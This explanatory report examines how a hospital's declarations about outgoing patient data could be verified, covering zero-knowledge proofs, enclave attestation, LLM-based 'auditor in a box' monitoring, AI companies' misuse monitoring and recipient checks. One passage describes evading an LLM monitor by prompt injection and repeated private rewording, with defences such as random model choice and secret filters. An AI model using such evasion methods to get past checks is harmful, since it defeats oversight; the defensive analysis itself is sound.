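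But "the mayor's wife, admitted after the fire" identifies a patient without matching any pattern. Catching this takes judgement, which a program can only approximate with a classifier. This is a model that sorts texts into categories, here "identifying" and "harmless". P then becomes the statement that a particular classifier labelled this text "harmless", and the hospital has to prove that billions of multiplications were done correctly instead of a few comparisons.

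Researchers have mostly developed such proofs for a different purpose, to stop AI companies from secretly running a cheaper model than the one a customer pays for. *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) presents a system for models the size of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proves the output of much larger models, with about 30 billion parameters, and also describes FlashProve, a system from Anthropic. *Maverick* (2026) proposes a faster method without such proofs and gives another measurement of FlashProve.

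| System | Model | What it proves | Proving time and hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkGPT | GPT-2 | one run of the model | about 22 s on a CPU |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B, about 32 billion parameters | a sequence of 4,096 tokens | 92.5 s on one RTX PRO 6000 graphics processor |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, about 400 billion parameters, of which each token uses 16 billion | one token after a prompt of 1,024 tokens | 58.8 s on one H100 graphics processor |

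FlashProve's single token, a word or part of a word, is enough for a classifier that answers yes or no. If the hospital's 10,000 monthly outputs were all letters of about 1,000 tokens, one H100 could prove the classifier's answers for all of them in just under seven days. Solberg's figures for FlashProve in batches of 24 work out at about nine seconds per prompt, which would cut the total to just over a day.

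*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), an article on the resources needed for proofs of AI inference and training, including training with differential privacy, says that verifying a proof takes little computation and that generating it is the bottleneck. This is true of DNS queries but less so of large models. FlashProve takes about 21 seconds to verify a proof, or 58 hours for the month's letters. Solberg's proof for 4,096 tokens takes 19 seconds to verify on one processor core and is 135 megabytes.

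Other published timings call for caution. *NanoZK* (2026) projects its graphics-processor times for GPT-2 from measurements of much smaller models on ordinary processors, according to its appendix. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* traces a figure of 150 seconds per token for an eight-billion-parameter model to a preprint that describes no experimental set-up.

### Hiding the letter instead of the model

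The hospital has to hide the prompt, because the prompt contains the letter, but it could use a public model. An AI company, by contrast, wants to hide its model from a customer who already knows the prompt.

Sable can't replace reading in its present form, because its proofs aren't zero-knowledge and the statement the verifier checks includes the prompt. FlashProve hides the model's parameters. A zero-knowledge system can in principle keep the prompt secret too, but someone would have to adapt FlashProve to do this. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) comes closer, because its design also conceals hidden prompts. However, it took 450 seconds of graphics-processor time on a model with only 0.6 billion parameters, and Song says the argument that this version reveals no secret information is still incomplete.

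The proof also covers a slightly different model from the one people normally use. Language models calculate with rounded decimals, and the results can change slightly with the order of operations. A proof needs exact arithmetic, so Solberg replaces the model with a version that uses whole numbers. For Qwen2.5-32B, this version had the same most likely next token as the original at 86.3% of positions in a test text. For two other models, the change lowered scores on tests of knowledge and mathematics by at most 1.7 percentage points. A reviewer would have to measure the classifier's error rate on the whole-number version, because the hospital runs that version.

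The error rate matters because the proof doesn't change it. If the classifier labels the sentence about the mayor's wife harmless, the hospital can produce a valid proof that the classifier gave that answer. The hospital can also reword a letter and rerun the classifier in private until the letter passes. The reviewer sees one valid proof and never learns about the failed attempts. Running the classifier in a secure enclave, a hardware-isolated part of a computer, would take much less computation than proving its answer but wouldn't correct its mistakes either.

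### Where the data came from, and where they go

The hospital knows what P checks, so it can prepare the payload to pass. If the smallest group contains three patients, the hospital could invent seven more with the same age, sex and postcode. The table would then pass the test for k = 10, but the university would unknowingly include invented patients in its research.

Balan and colleagues treat the authenticity of raw data as a separate step, which might rely on digital signatures from the source. In 2025 they knew of no system that linked proofs from the raw data to a model's answer. *DECO* (2019) offers one way to begin, by letting someone prove to a third party that data came from a particular web server. If an outside laboratory supplied the blood results, requiring the hospital to prove that every row of the table matches one of them would expose the seven invented patients, unless the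 laboratory had helped to invent them. The proof would not detect mistakes in the laboratory's own records.

Operators can also hide content from the check. Grubbs and colleagues accept that users may get around their middlebox by encrypting a message before the channel encrypts it again ("inner encryption"). The hospital could put encrypted names in a column that P treats as meaningless reference numbers and send the key by post. A strict format for every column would leave less room for this, but even permitted values can carry a code.

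Faulty software is another risk. According to Solberg, Anthropic verified FlashProve's protocol with a proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical proofs, but checked the code that runs the protocol only by testing it. An error in that code might let a false statement through.

There is no suitable P for the declared purpose, because the payload doesn't determine how it will be used. The hospital could prove that a table labelled "research" contains no names or telephone numbers, which would rule out some obvious misuse. But a sponsor could still use the same table to plan a marketing campaign by postcode.

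## Can software in a secure enclave read for the reviewer?

Software in a secure enclave can read all of the hospital's 10,000 monthly outputs and give the reviewer only a pass or a fail for each. The software can include a language model, so the method also works for letters. Running the check in an enclave takes far less computation than a mathematical proof of the same answer, but the reviewer has to trust the maker of the chip, whoever has physical access to the machine, and the model's judgement. OpenAI and Anthropic both announced systems in 2026 in which software searches customers' data for misuse and no employee sees the data. Neither has published enough for outsiders to confirm this.

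### What an enclave protects

On an ordinary computer, whoever administers the machine can read everything in its memory. Cloud providers run many customers' programs on one computer as virtual machines, which behave like separate computers, and the software that manages them can read the memory of each. An enclave prevents this by having the processor encrypt data before sending it to the memory chips. The processor generates the encryption key at start-up, and no software can read the key. The managing software still decides where the data is stored, but can read it only in encrypted form.

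*On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) traces how enclaves became practical for AI. Early versions such as Intel's SGX had little memory, and developers had to write software specially for them. Newer processors from AMD and Intel protect a whole virtual machine, so ordinary programs can run inside one. Language models also need graphics processors, which have their own memory. Nvidia's H100 has a confidential mode that encrypts its traffic with the main processor. A model with 31 billion parameters takes up 62 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, which fits on one H100, but the largest models are too big for a single enclave.

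Encrypted memory doesn't control what the program sends out. In one of Gloria Z's examples, someone runs a personal assistant in an Amazon enclave. Amazon can't read the assistant's memory, but the assistant sends every prompt to Claude, so Anthropic receives them. The hospital therefore has to know which program is running before it hands over any patient data. The reviewer has to know too, because a different program might approve everything.

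### What the reviewer compares

Remote attestation establishes which program the machine started. The machine loads its software in stages, from the firmware through the operating system to the application. It hashes each stage and adds the hash to a running value called the measurement:

$$M_i = H(M_{i-1} \,\|\, H(s_i))$$

Here $s_i$ is the software loaded at stage $i$ and $H$ is the hash function. Changing the software at any stage therefore changes the final value, and no later stage can undo this.

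The chip puts the measurement in a report and signs it with a key that belongs to that chip alone. The chip's maker certifies the key, which lets the reviewer confirm that the signature came from one of the maker's chips. The report should also contain a random number that the reviewer has just chosen, so that nobody can reuse an old report, and a hash of the enclave's own public key, so that nobody can substitute another key.

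The reviewer then makes three comparisons:

1. The certificates lead back to the chip's maker, and the firmware is not a version with known holes.
2. The random number is the one the reviewer chose.
3. The measurement equals the value that the agreed program should produce.

The reviewer, or an expert the reviewer trusts, should compute the expected value independently instead of relying on the hospital for it. They can read the published source code, build the program and compute its measurement. If this matches the measurement in the attestation, the enclave is running the program they read. If nobody has read the code, attestation shows only that an unknown program is running unaltered. Gloria Z points out that such a program might guarantee privacy, or guarantee that someone keeps all of the user's personal data.

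The hospital could publish a script and never run it on the sepsis table. An attested enclave can sign its result, which ties the result to the program that produced it. But attestation measures the software at launch, so it doesn't rule out a bug that lets an attacker take over later. The model's parameters are usually in a separate file, so the program should also hash that file and refuse to run if the hash doesn't match the agreed model's.

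### A plan that both sides sign

Shumailov and colleagues argue that a capable model can take the role of a trusted third party, which would permit secure computations that were previously infeasible. They call such an arrangement a trusted capable model environment. A 2026 design known as "auditor in a box" applies the idea by running an open language model in an enclave. *Enabling Verifiably-Scoped Monitoring through Large Language Models and Trusted Compute* presents the protocol for an AI developer that wants to monitor how a customer uses its models. With the reviewer as the monitor and the hospital as the monitored party, it could work like this:

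1. The hospital and the reviewer write a plan, which lists the inputs, the steps and the permitted results. Each step is either a short program or a question to a named open model. Both sides sign the plan.
2. The enclave generates a pair of keys and publishes the public key with its attestation. The private key never leaves the enclave unencrypted.
3. The hospital encrypts each payload with the public key and sends it in, along with the declaration and the random number from the commitment.
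4. The software decrypts the payload, recomputes the commitment and carries out the plan. For the sepsis table, a program counts the smallest group. For a letter declared anonymous, the model judges whether the text identifies the patient.
5. Fixed code reduces the answer to "pass" or "fail", and the enclave signs it together with the commitment and the declaration.

The commitment is an addition to the published design. Without it, the hospital could show the enclave a harmless letter and send University X a different one.

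The last step uses fixed code because language models are unpredictable. If the model malfunctions and writes out a patient's name, the code still releases only one bit for that output. At 10,000 outputs a month, that comes to 10,000 bits, or 1,250 bytes, which is less than a typical referral letter. A monthly count of failures would need only 14 bits, but the reviewer wouldn't know which outputs to follow up. The one-bit limit applies to each run, so the plan should also restrict how many questions the reviewer can ask about the same payload.

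An AI developer looking for misuse needs to compare conversations over days or weeks, so in its version of the design the developer stores them encrypted with the enclave's public key and can't read them. The designers acknowledge that this is no longer zero data retention, because the logs exist and poor security could still expose them.

The private key is also tied to one program on one chip. An updated program has a different measurement and can't open the old logs unless somebody has arranged a handover. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a conference talk on protecting data during safety checks, Tetali lists software updates among the challenges of such systems. Tetali leads a team at OpenAI that builds privacy infrastructure for its models.

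### The work-or-personal demonstration

The designers have released the code with a demonstration. In it, a user uploads a batch of her own chat messages, and a fictional AI company may ask only what percentage are about work and what percentage are personal.

The software first uses a model to check whether the company's question conforms to a published monitoring policy. If it does, Gemma 4, an open model from Google with 31 billion parameters, sorts the conversations. A fixed program then scans the result for personal details and enforces a minimum group size of three. After a final check against the policy, the company receives the totals but none of the text.

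The demonstration shows that the parts work together in a real enclave, but it isn't secure. Anyone can sign in as both parties and see each side's data. Plans and data may disappear when the enclave restarts. Nobody with a real interest in defeating the system has tried to.

Agreeing on a plan may also be harder than the five steps suggest. A model may answer "Does this letter identify the patient?" and "Could a neighbour recognise the patient?" differently for the same letter, even though the questions look similar. The designers have begun to build tools that show both sides how a model answers a question on unfamiliar data. The hospital and the reviewer could start with a few hundred invented letters and discuss the ones where they disagree with the model.

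### How many alarms are real?

Suppose that 200 of the hospital's 10,000 declarations are false, and that the model catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the true ones. It would catch 190 false declarations, miss ten, and wrongly flag 98 of the 9,800 true ones. About a third of its 288 flags would therefore be wrong, even though it correctly clears 99% of the true declarations.

The proportion depends heavily on how many declarations are false to begin with. If q is that share, s the share of false declarations the model catches and f the share of true ones it wrongly flags, then

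$$\text{share of alarms that are real} = \frac{s\,q}{s\,q + f\,(1-q)}$$

| False declarations among 10,000 | Real alarms | False alarms | Missed | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 950 | 90 | 50 | 91% |
| 200 | 190 | 98 | 10 | 66% |
| 20 | 19 | 100 | 1 | 16% |

The more honest the hospital is, the less an alarm means. An alarm should therefore lead to an inquiry, not directly to a fine.

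Even so, a much smaller penalty would deter the hospital from lying if software in an enclave checked every output. A false "k = 10" gains the hospital €5,000, and with 313 audits a month the reviewer needed a penalty of €200,000. With every output checked, about €5,300 is enough if the rates above hold, and even a start-up with €40,000 could pay that. This assumes that the model also catches 95% of deliberate lies, which are probably harder to catch than mistakes.

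The auditor in a box lets the flagged party appeal a false alarm by presenting evidence within a set time. The party can correct a small fault in the data, such as a typing error, and show that the flag disappears, or it can propose another question whose answer explains the flag. For example, if the model flags an anonymous letter because it contains the name "Florence Nightingale", the hospital could ask the enclave to check the name against its list of wards. The enclave evaluates the appeal, so the reviewer never sees the letter.

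A public ledger records every appeal, including failed ones, and the model adds a few words about each successful one, such as "Corrected a misspelled name". Someone who keeps submitting slightly different versions, hoping one will pass, leaves a long record of rejections.

The designers seem too optimistic in believing that this can settle basically any dispute. They reason that a wrongly flagged party will have exonerating evidence and a guilty one won't, but while the hospital can document the name of a ward, it can't document that nobody in the village would recognise a patient. For declarations, the process also needs a rule that if the hospital corrects a letter to remove a flag, it must send out the corrected version. The ten missed declarations would still go undetected, because nobody appeals against a wrong pass.

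Because appeals correct false alarms, the designers think they can use a more sensitive model. Suppose it catches 99% of the false declarations but wrongly flags 5% of the true ones. With 200 false declarations and 9,800 true ones, it raises 198 real alarms and 490 false ones. It catches eight more false declarations than the less sensitive model but raises 392 more false alarms. At ten minutes per appeal, the hospital's staff would spend another 65 hours a month on them. This might be worthwhile for data sets that could expose thousands of patients, but hardly for routine letters.

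### The dispute over zero data retention

AI companies faced a similar problem in 2026, when they wanted to search for misuse in content that their customers didn't want them to keep. Under zero data retention, software can check each exchange as it happens but can't compare it with earlier ones, because they aren't kept. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* describes an example that OpenAI's Aleah Houze gave reporters, in which someone asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access in another. Each question could be innocent, but together they may point to a planned attack.

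In June, Anthropic announced that it would keep all prompts and responses from its most capable models, Mythos and Fable, for 30 days. The rule did not cover the latest Opus model, according to Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*. Anthropic argued that the most sophisticated misuse spreads over many sessions and accounts. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) notes that the company never claimed detection required exactly 30 days.

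Many regulated firms accepted the argument but still couldn't use the models, because they would have had to notify their customers and rewrite contracts. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* recounts that the ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models on secret puzzles, declined to run its verified tests of Fable 5. In an August risk report that Axios quotes, Anthropic conceded that the policy posed "real risks to our business success" but called it essential for detecting sophisticated attacks.

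On 19 August, OpenAI previewed an alternative called Private Safety Processing. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), automated systems search related interactions for patterns, and OpenAI receives only a narrowly defined signal about the kind of activity. The content stays on infrastructure that the customer controls. OpenAI was also developing an option to store the content on its own servers, encrypted with the customer's keys.

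Less than two weeks later, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which keeps the 30-day requirement but lets customers store the data in their own cloud accounts. TechRadar's *Fable enterprise user data won't be retained by Anthropic* reports that customers had told Anthropic that the person who reviews flagged material "needs to be one of their own". Until the system was ready for them, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and 5.1 with zero data retention.

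*Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* (Metz) describes the version Anthropic began to release in late November. The cloud service runs Anthropic's software, which occasionally scans the stored data for 15 minutes. If it finds something suspicious, the customer gets an alert with details of the transcripts. Anthropic also gets an alert but can't open the data that triggered it.

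| | Private Safety Processing (OpenAI) | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|
| Where the content stays | with the customer, or encrypted on OpenAI's servers | in the customer's cloud account, for 30 days |
| Who holds the keys | the customer | the customer |
| What the AI company receives | the category and severity of an alert | an alert without access to the related data |
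| What the customer receives | the full alert | an alert with details of the transcripts |
| State in late November 2026 | rollout under way since September | early version for business customers |
| Announced use of attestation | none | none |

The 22 September start date for OpenAI's rollout comes from *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, a blog post by the consultancy Convective. OpenAI had also promised a technical white paper for September, but press reports from late November describe the system without mentioning one, so the paper may not have appeared.

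### What outsiders can confirm

A customer of either company can confirm part of this. A bank that uses Anthropic's system can check that the transcripts are in its own cloud account and see in its audit log when somebody or something opened them. The log doesn't record what the software searched for. To learn what an alert contains, the bank would have to inspect the software or its outgoing traffic, and neither company has explained whether customers can do this. People outside the bank can't even confirm where the transcripts are without the bank's help.

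*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* stresses that "our employees can't see it" doesn't mean "our systems can't see it", because the company's software has to decrypt the content to scan it. When the article appeared, neither company had disclosed its exact criteria for misuse or published an independent audit. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst quoted in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), considers OpenAI's design entirely feasible and thinks the difficulty is verifying it.

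Attestation would let a customer confirm that the scanning software is the version an independent auditor has read. OpenAI's announcement of Private Safety Processing doesn't mention enclaves or attestation, and neither does the coverage of Anthropic's system. Either company may use them without having announced it.

OpenAI claims attestation for a separate product, Private Inference, which is meant to hide prompts and responses from the company even while its model processes them. It began testing the product with a small group of customers on 25 November. Faisal's *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (2026) relays the company's description of "attested confidential environments" whose security others can verify. But IT之家's *迈出“全民隐私智能”第一步* reported a day later that OpenAI had not disclosed the technical details. To verify an attestation, customers need the expected measurement and someone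 who has read the code behind it. On 28 November, *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026) still described the product as a closed test with no date for a wider launch.

Both companies' misuse monitoring gives the details of an alert to the customer, who decides what to do about them. This suits a bank that wants to catch a thief using an employee's password. For checking declarations, it is a larger drawback than the missing documents, because if the hospital itself has attached a false "k = 10", the evidence would go to the hospital. Checking declarations requires an enclave that sends each verdict straight to the reviewer.

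An OpenAI customer who appeals an alert can choose to share the relevant content with the company, whereas the auditor in a box examines the evidence inside the enclave. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* noted in August that OpenAI had explained little about false positives. A hospital with a hundred false alarms a month would soon disclose a good deal of patient data if it had to share a letter for each appeal.

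### Attacks on the hardware

Researchers have repeatedly broken enclaves and published further attacks in 2025 and 2026. Some attacks require physical access to the server and fairly cheap equipment that intercepts traffic between the processor and memory. In several cases, researchers recovered keys that sign attestations. Other attacks require only control of the software that manages the virtual machines. Manufacturers can often fix the flaws behind these software attacks with updates, but they generally regard physical attacks as outside what their enclaves are designed to withstand.

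The harm from an attack on the enclave depends on who holds the machine. If the machine is in the hospital's own server room, exposing the payloads does almost no harm, because the hospital is already allowed to read them. But if the hospital stole the signing key, it could forge a "pass" for checks that never ran. If the reviewer holds the machine, the reviewer could read the patients' data but would have nothing to gain from forging passes.

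The enclave therefore seems best placed with a cloud provider that neither side controls. The reviewer should also accept attestations only from chips registered in advance, because otherwise an attacker could forge one with a key stolen from any genuine chip of the same type. Some risk remains because the provider's staff have physical access, but an attacker would need an accomplice among them.

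As a further check on the enclave, an authorised doctor could open a random sample of the month's passed outputs and re-examine them by hand. This would expose wrong passes caused by forgery or by the model's errors.

Gloria Z thinks the biggest problem is that hardware is difficult to audit. Few people can examine a finished chip for a flaw or a deliberate back door, whereas anyone can read published software. This is a serious objection when two rival states want to verify a treaty and one of them makes the chips. It is less serious for a hospital and its regulator, which probably already trust the same manufacturers with their patient records.

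### Text that misleads the model

The reading model takes its input from the party it is meant to check. Someone at the hospital could add wording to a letter that gets the model to approve it (a form of prompt injection). Such attempts usually fail at first, but the model is open, so the hospital can test them on its own copy until one works.

One defence is to approve several models in the plan and have the enclave pick one at random for each output. Wording that deceives only one of three models is then flagged two times out of three. The protection is weaker if the models were trained on similar data, because the same wording may deceive all of them.

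Each side can also place its own filter in front of the model and keep the filter's workings secret. The hospital can't practise against a filter it has never seen. The reviewer's filter would read the letter, so the enclave must prevent it from changing anything and limit its output to a few bits. Contracts can add a penalty for every attempt that a filter catches.

The hospital may not need tricks, since it can reword a letter until the model passes it. This is fine if the final version is anonymous, but the model may also pass wording that still lets a neighbour recognise the patient. It may catch 95% of the mistakes that staff make by accident but a much smaller share of the identifying letters that someone has reworded to get past it. The reviewer should therefore have outsiders try to get identifying letters past the model before relying on its error rate.

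None of this affects a program that counts rows, because the text in the table can't change how it counts. The plan should use fixed code instead of a model wherever fixed code can do the check.

### Does this make surveillance easier?

A classifier that looks for requests about biological weapons can look for political opinions just as easily, because only the description of what to flag has to change. Similarly, a reviewer who began by checking whether letters are anonymous could later ask which of them mention an abortion. *Enabling Verifiably-Scoped Monitoring* points out that people under such monitoring have no technical way to verify that it stays within its stated scope.

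The enclave evaluates only the questions in a plan signed by both sides, and any change to the plan requires new signatures from both. Secretly extending the plan would require the hospital's cooperation or a successful attack on the enclave. Gloria Z, who considers the loss of privacy in the name of AI governance one of the worst possible outcomes, also suggests that the software could run safety checks as a compulsory step, without anyone collecting people's conversations.

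The protection depends on how precise the plan is. In the demonstration, the company submits its own question and a model decides whether it fits the policy, so a vague policy could let intrusive questions through. The hospital would be safer if the plan listed the exact wording of every permitted question.

A signature also doesn't show that the hospital was free to refuse. A hospital that needs the reviewer's approval to send anything out may sign whatever the reviewer proposes. The patients whose data are at stake don't sign at all. Publishing the plans would at least let patients and journalists see when the questions become broader.

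Courts and other outsiders may also seek stored data. In 2025, the court hearing the New York Times' copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve chat logs it would normally have deleted. OpenAI said customers with zero data retention were unaffected because it had never kept their data. If only the enclave could open an AI company's logs, the company couldn't decrypt them to comply with such an order. But a court with authority over both parties might order them to sign a broader plan.

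## Can the declared recipient be verified?

A reviewer can verify the recipient up to the moment of delivery, but has much less evidence afterwards. The recipient is the easiest of the three declared items to check, because delivery leaves evidence that the reviewer can use without reading the content. The table must be sent to an address, somebody must be able to decrypt it, and a second organisation can confirm from its own records that it arrived.

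### Four kinds of evidence

| Evidence | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Network destination | a file went to a server at this address | who runs the server and who reads the file |
| Encryption to University X's registered key | only someone with the matching private key can open this copy | whether it arrived, and whether the hospital sent other copies elsewhere |
| Receipt signed by University X | someone with the university's signing key confirmed this payload | whether that person had the right to sign, and where the table went next |
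| The hospital's delivery log | what the hospital's software recorded | whether anyone has edited the log |

The log is the weakest evidence because the hospital writes it. Basu's tool receipts have the same weakness because the agent's own software signs them. The network destination is better evidence if the reviewer runs the gateway and sees the destination directly. But many organisations keep their mail and files with a cloud provider, so the address may lead to Microsoft or Amazon rather than identify the recipient. The signed receipt is the best single piece of evidence because the hospital can't produce it alone.

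### From key lookup to receipt

Suppose University X has registered two public keys, one for encrypting files to it and one for checking its signatures. The delivery could then work like this:

1. The hospital looks up both keys in a register that the reviewer also uses. This stops an impostor who e-mails the hospital a "new key for University X".
2. The hospital's software puts the table in a package with the random number from its commitment c. It encrypts the package with a fresh key K, and encrypts K with the university's public key. Anyone who intercepts the two files, or receives them by mistake, can't read them.
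3. The hospital signs the declaration together with c, a serial number and the hashes of both files, and sends all this to the reviewer. It can't name a different recipient later.
4. The gateway compares the outgoing files with the hashes and forwards them to the university's address. This stops the hospital from swapping the files at the last moment.
5. University X decrypts the package, recomputes c and signs a receipt. The hospital therefore can't claim a delivery that never happened, or commit to a harmless table for the auditors while sending the university another one.
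6. The reviewer checks the receipt with the signing key from the register.

With D for the signed declaration, n for the serial number and t for the time, the receipt is

$$\text{receipt} = \mathrm{Sign}_X\big(H(D) \,\|\, c \,\|\, n \,\|\, t\big)$$

The serial number keeps the hospital from presenting an old receipt for a new delivery.

University X could also read the table and never sign. To prevent this, the gateway can deliver the encrypted package first and hold back the encrypted K until the university has signed for the package. The gateway can't decrypt K, so it can't read the table. The university might still refuse to confirm c after reading the table, but the reviewer will already have its signature for the package.

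Payment systems for AI agents already use similar parts. In Google's Agent Payments Protocol, as described in *Provable Authority* (2026), a hash ties the user's signed authorisation to the contents of the transaction, and the system returns a receipt. Lan and colleagues have since added a rule that each authorisation works only once.

None of these steps helps if the hospital and the university collude. University X can sign for a table that the hospital has sent to a sponsor by courier, and no signature scheme can prevent this, because both of them can read and copy the table. Collusion puts more money at risk than lying alone. If discovery costs each of them €200,000, the expected loss exceeds the €5,000 gain once the chance of discovery is above 1.25%, compared with 2.5% for one organisation lying alone. But two organisations with matching records are also harder to catch.

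### Whose key is it?

Certificate authorities certify who owns a public key, but for most websites they check only that the applicant controls the domain name. Someone who registers "university-x-research.org" can therefore get a valid certificate for it. Stricter certificates require proof that the organisation legally exists, which a shell company can supply. The reviewer would do better to keep a register of recipients and confirm each key through a contact it already knows.

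Authorities also make mistakes. In 2011, intruders at the Dutch authority DigiNotar issued hundreds of false certificates, including one for Google. Public logs now make such certificates easier to discover. Each log hashes its entries into a tree, so nobody can remove one undetected. Chrome and Safari reject website certificates missing from the logs. University X can search the logs for its own name and object to any certificate it didn't request. The hospital's register could have a similar log, but it would help only if the university checked it.

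Even a correct register doesn't show who is using a key or an account. In January 2026, Epic, an American maker of patient-record software, sued several companies over their use of national health-data networks, including SelfRx, which manages chronic conditions. According to Epic's *Abuse on the Interoperability Networks*, somebody took more than 100,000 patient records under SelfRx's entry in a network directory. SelfRx's founder swore that the company had requested records for only 21 patients and that he didn't know who had taken the rest. *Epic dismisses claims against SelfRx in medical record misuse lawsuit* (Olsen, 2026) reported in June that Epic was dropping its claims against the company. Epic still wanted to know who had used SelfRx's credentials and where the records had gone, according to Axios' *Why health data sharing is leaving patients exposed* (2026).

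If the founder's account is correct, SelfRx would probably have noticed the problem from a regular list of the deliveries made in its name. The reviewer could send University X such a list every month.

### When the recipient is an AI agent

University X might receive the table through its own AI agent. SPIFFE, the most mature of the identity standards that Otsuka and colleagues examined, gives short-lived certificates to running programs. Before issuing one, its software checks properties of the program, such as the account it runs under and the hash of its software image. Another program on the same machine therefore can't get the same certificate just by requesting it.

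Agents from different organisations can find each other through Google's A2A protocol. Each operator publishes an "agent card" that lists the agent's name, address and skills. The operator can sign the card, but no third party confirms its contents. The card is therefore another self-declared label, and anyone could publish one for a "University X Research Agent".

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects agents to tools and data. Its specification includes optional support for OAuth 2.1, a standard for giving a program limited access to an account without sharing the password. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) finds that A2A and MCP cover the identity of the two endpoints and coarse permissions, while finer controls exist mainly as research proposals. *AIP* (2026) cites a 2025 scan in which the security company Knostic found no authentication on any of about 2,000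 MCP servers.

These standards leave the most unresolved when one agent acts for another. Suppose University X's agent passes the sepsis table to a statistics contractor's agent, which hires a third agent to clean the data. OAuth can handle the first step, because an access token can name both the person who granted access and the agent using it. But Otsuka and colleagues found no deployed protocol that can prove, at the third or fourth step, which person authorised which agent to do what. Each agent should pass on only some of its own permissions, but software can't reliably tell whether permissions have grown between steps, because services have no shared vocabulary for comparing them.

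*AIP* proposes a token that accumulates a verifiable record of each handover. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) argues that a delegation should also state its constraints and purposes, which existing standards can express only to a limited extent. The American standards institute NIST is at an earlier stage. In February it published a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), which announces a November conference talk about the next steps.

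Many organisations don't use the standards that exist. In a survey cited by Otsuka and colleagues, only 21.9% treated agents as having their own identities, and 45.6% ran them on shared access keys. If five agents at University X share one key, a receipt can't show which of them took the table. The receipt would still support the declaration, which names only the university, because the university is responsible for all five. The gap becomes serious when the table reaches a party the declaration doesn't mention, the contractor.

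### When the recipient passes it on

The first recipient may be an intermediary. GuardDog Telehealth, another defendant in Epic's lawsuit, obtained patient records as a provider of remote care. TechTarget's *Epic v. Health Gorilla* reports that in March 2026 GuardDog admitted in a court filing that its business had been to request and summarise medical records and give them to law firms. Days later, one of GuardDog's owners said in a joint press release with Health Gorilla, the company that had connected it to the network, that its services had been for treatment. If the filing is accurate, a declaration of "GuardDog" as the recipient would have been true and a signed receipt genuine, but neither would have named the law firms.

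Onward transfer can also undermine the declared anonymisation, because the next recipient may hold other data that identify the patients.

Banks also have to verify a declared recipient, the payee. When someone sends more than €1,000 out of the European Union, their bank must attach the payer's name, account number and further details such as an address, along with the payee's name and account number. The payer's bank verifies the payer, the payee's bank is supposed to verify the payee, and any bank in between has to pass the data on. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area must also check whether the payee's name matches the account number before the customer approves a transfer.

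The hospital could divide the work the same way by having someone who knows University X confirm the recipient. But a shell company can receive money under its own name and send it on in a new transfer that names itself as the payer. Both transfers then carry correct information, and neither shows that the original payer is connected to the final payee. Investigators can reconstruct the chain from the banks' records because money leaves an account when it is sent on. Data is harder to trace because copying a table leaves the original in place. There seems to be no reliable estimate of how many transfers carry false information.

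### How often are end-user certificates false?

To control onward transfer, export rules may require an exporter to obtain an end-user certificate before selling sensitive goods. In it, the buyer declares that it is the final user and promises not to resell the goods without permission. American officials then visit some buyers to check. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) checks buyers of goods with both civilian and military uses, and the State Department's Blue Lantern programme checks buyers of defence goods.

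| Checks | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| BIS, related to Russia and Belarus, fiscal 2022–2023 | 676 | 80% favourable, 6% unfavourable, 14% unverified |
| Blue Lantern, fiscal 2024 | 341 | more than a third unfavourable |
| Blue Lantern, fiscal 2025 | more than 350 | 27% unfavourable |

The BIS figures come from the U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026). The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg summarises the State Department's results in *Defense Export Checks Find Continued Problems* and *Defense Export Checks Find Compliance Improvements*.

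These percentages don't measure how often certificates are false. Officials mostly check shipments that already look risky, so they should find problems more often than they would among all exports. An unfavourable result also doesn't necessarily mean that anyone lied. In 2025, the most common reason for an unfavourable result under Blue Lantern was that the foreign party refused to cooperate (55 cases). In 20 cases officials couldn't confirm that anyone had ordered or received the goods, and in nine they couldn't confirm that the foreign party existed.

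Selection at BIS was inconsistent too. The Inspector General found that one specialist searched transactions from the past 12 months while another went back five years, and that most of those interviewed didn't say whether they used the official criteria.

If a deception succeeds, by contrast, the check counts as favourable. In *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a March 2026 press release from the U.S. Department of Justice, prosecutors allege that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers and posed as their final user, while many of them went on to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress* names the manufacturer as Super Micro. When the manufacturer audited the buyer, the defendants allegedly displayed thousands of non-working replicas in place of the servers. Before a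 government inspection, one defendant and a broker allegedly used a hair dryer to move labels and serial numbers onto replicas. No court has yet ruled on these accusations.

Finding the sepsis table at University X doesn't show whether a sponsor has it too, because the table can be copied. Server inspections don't have this problem, since a machine found in a warehouse elsewhere can't also be in China.

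### Contracts, audits and enclaves

A contract can forbid University X from passing the table on, require it to delete the table after the project and give the hospital the right to audit. These terms give a breach more serious consequences but don't make it easier to detect. The judgment proposed in GuardDog's case would bar the company from the networks and require it to delete the records, but nobody can confirm that a company has deleted its last copy.

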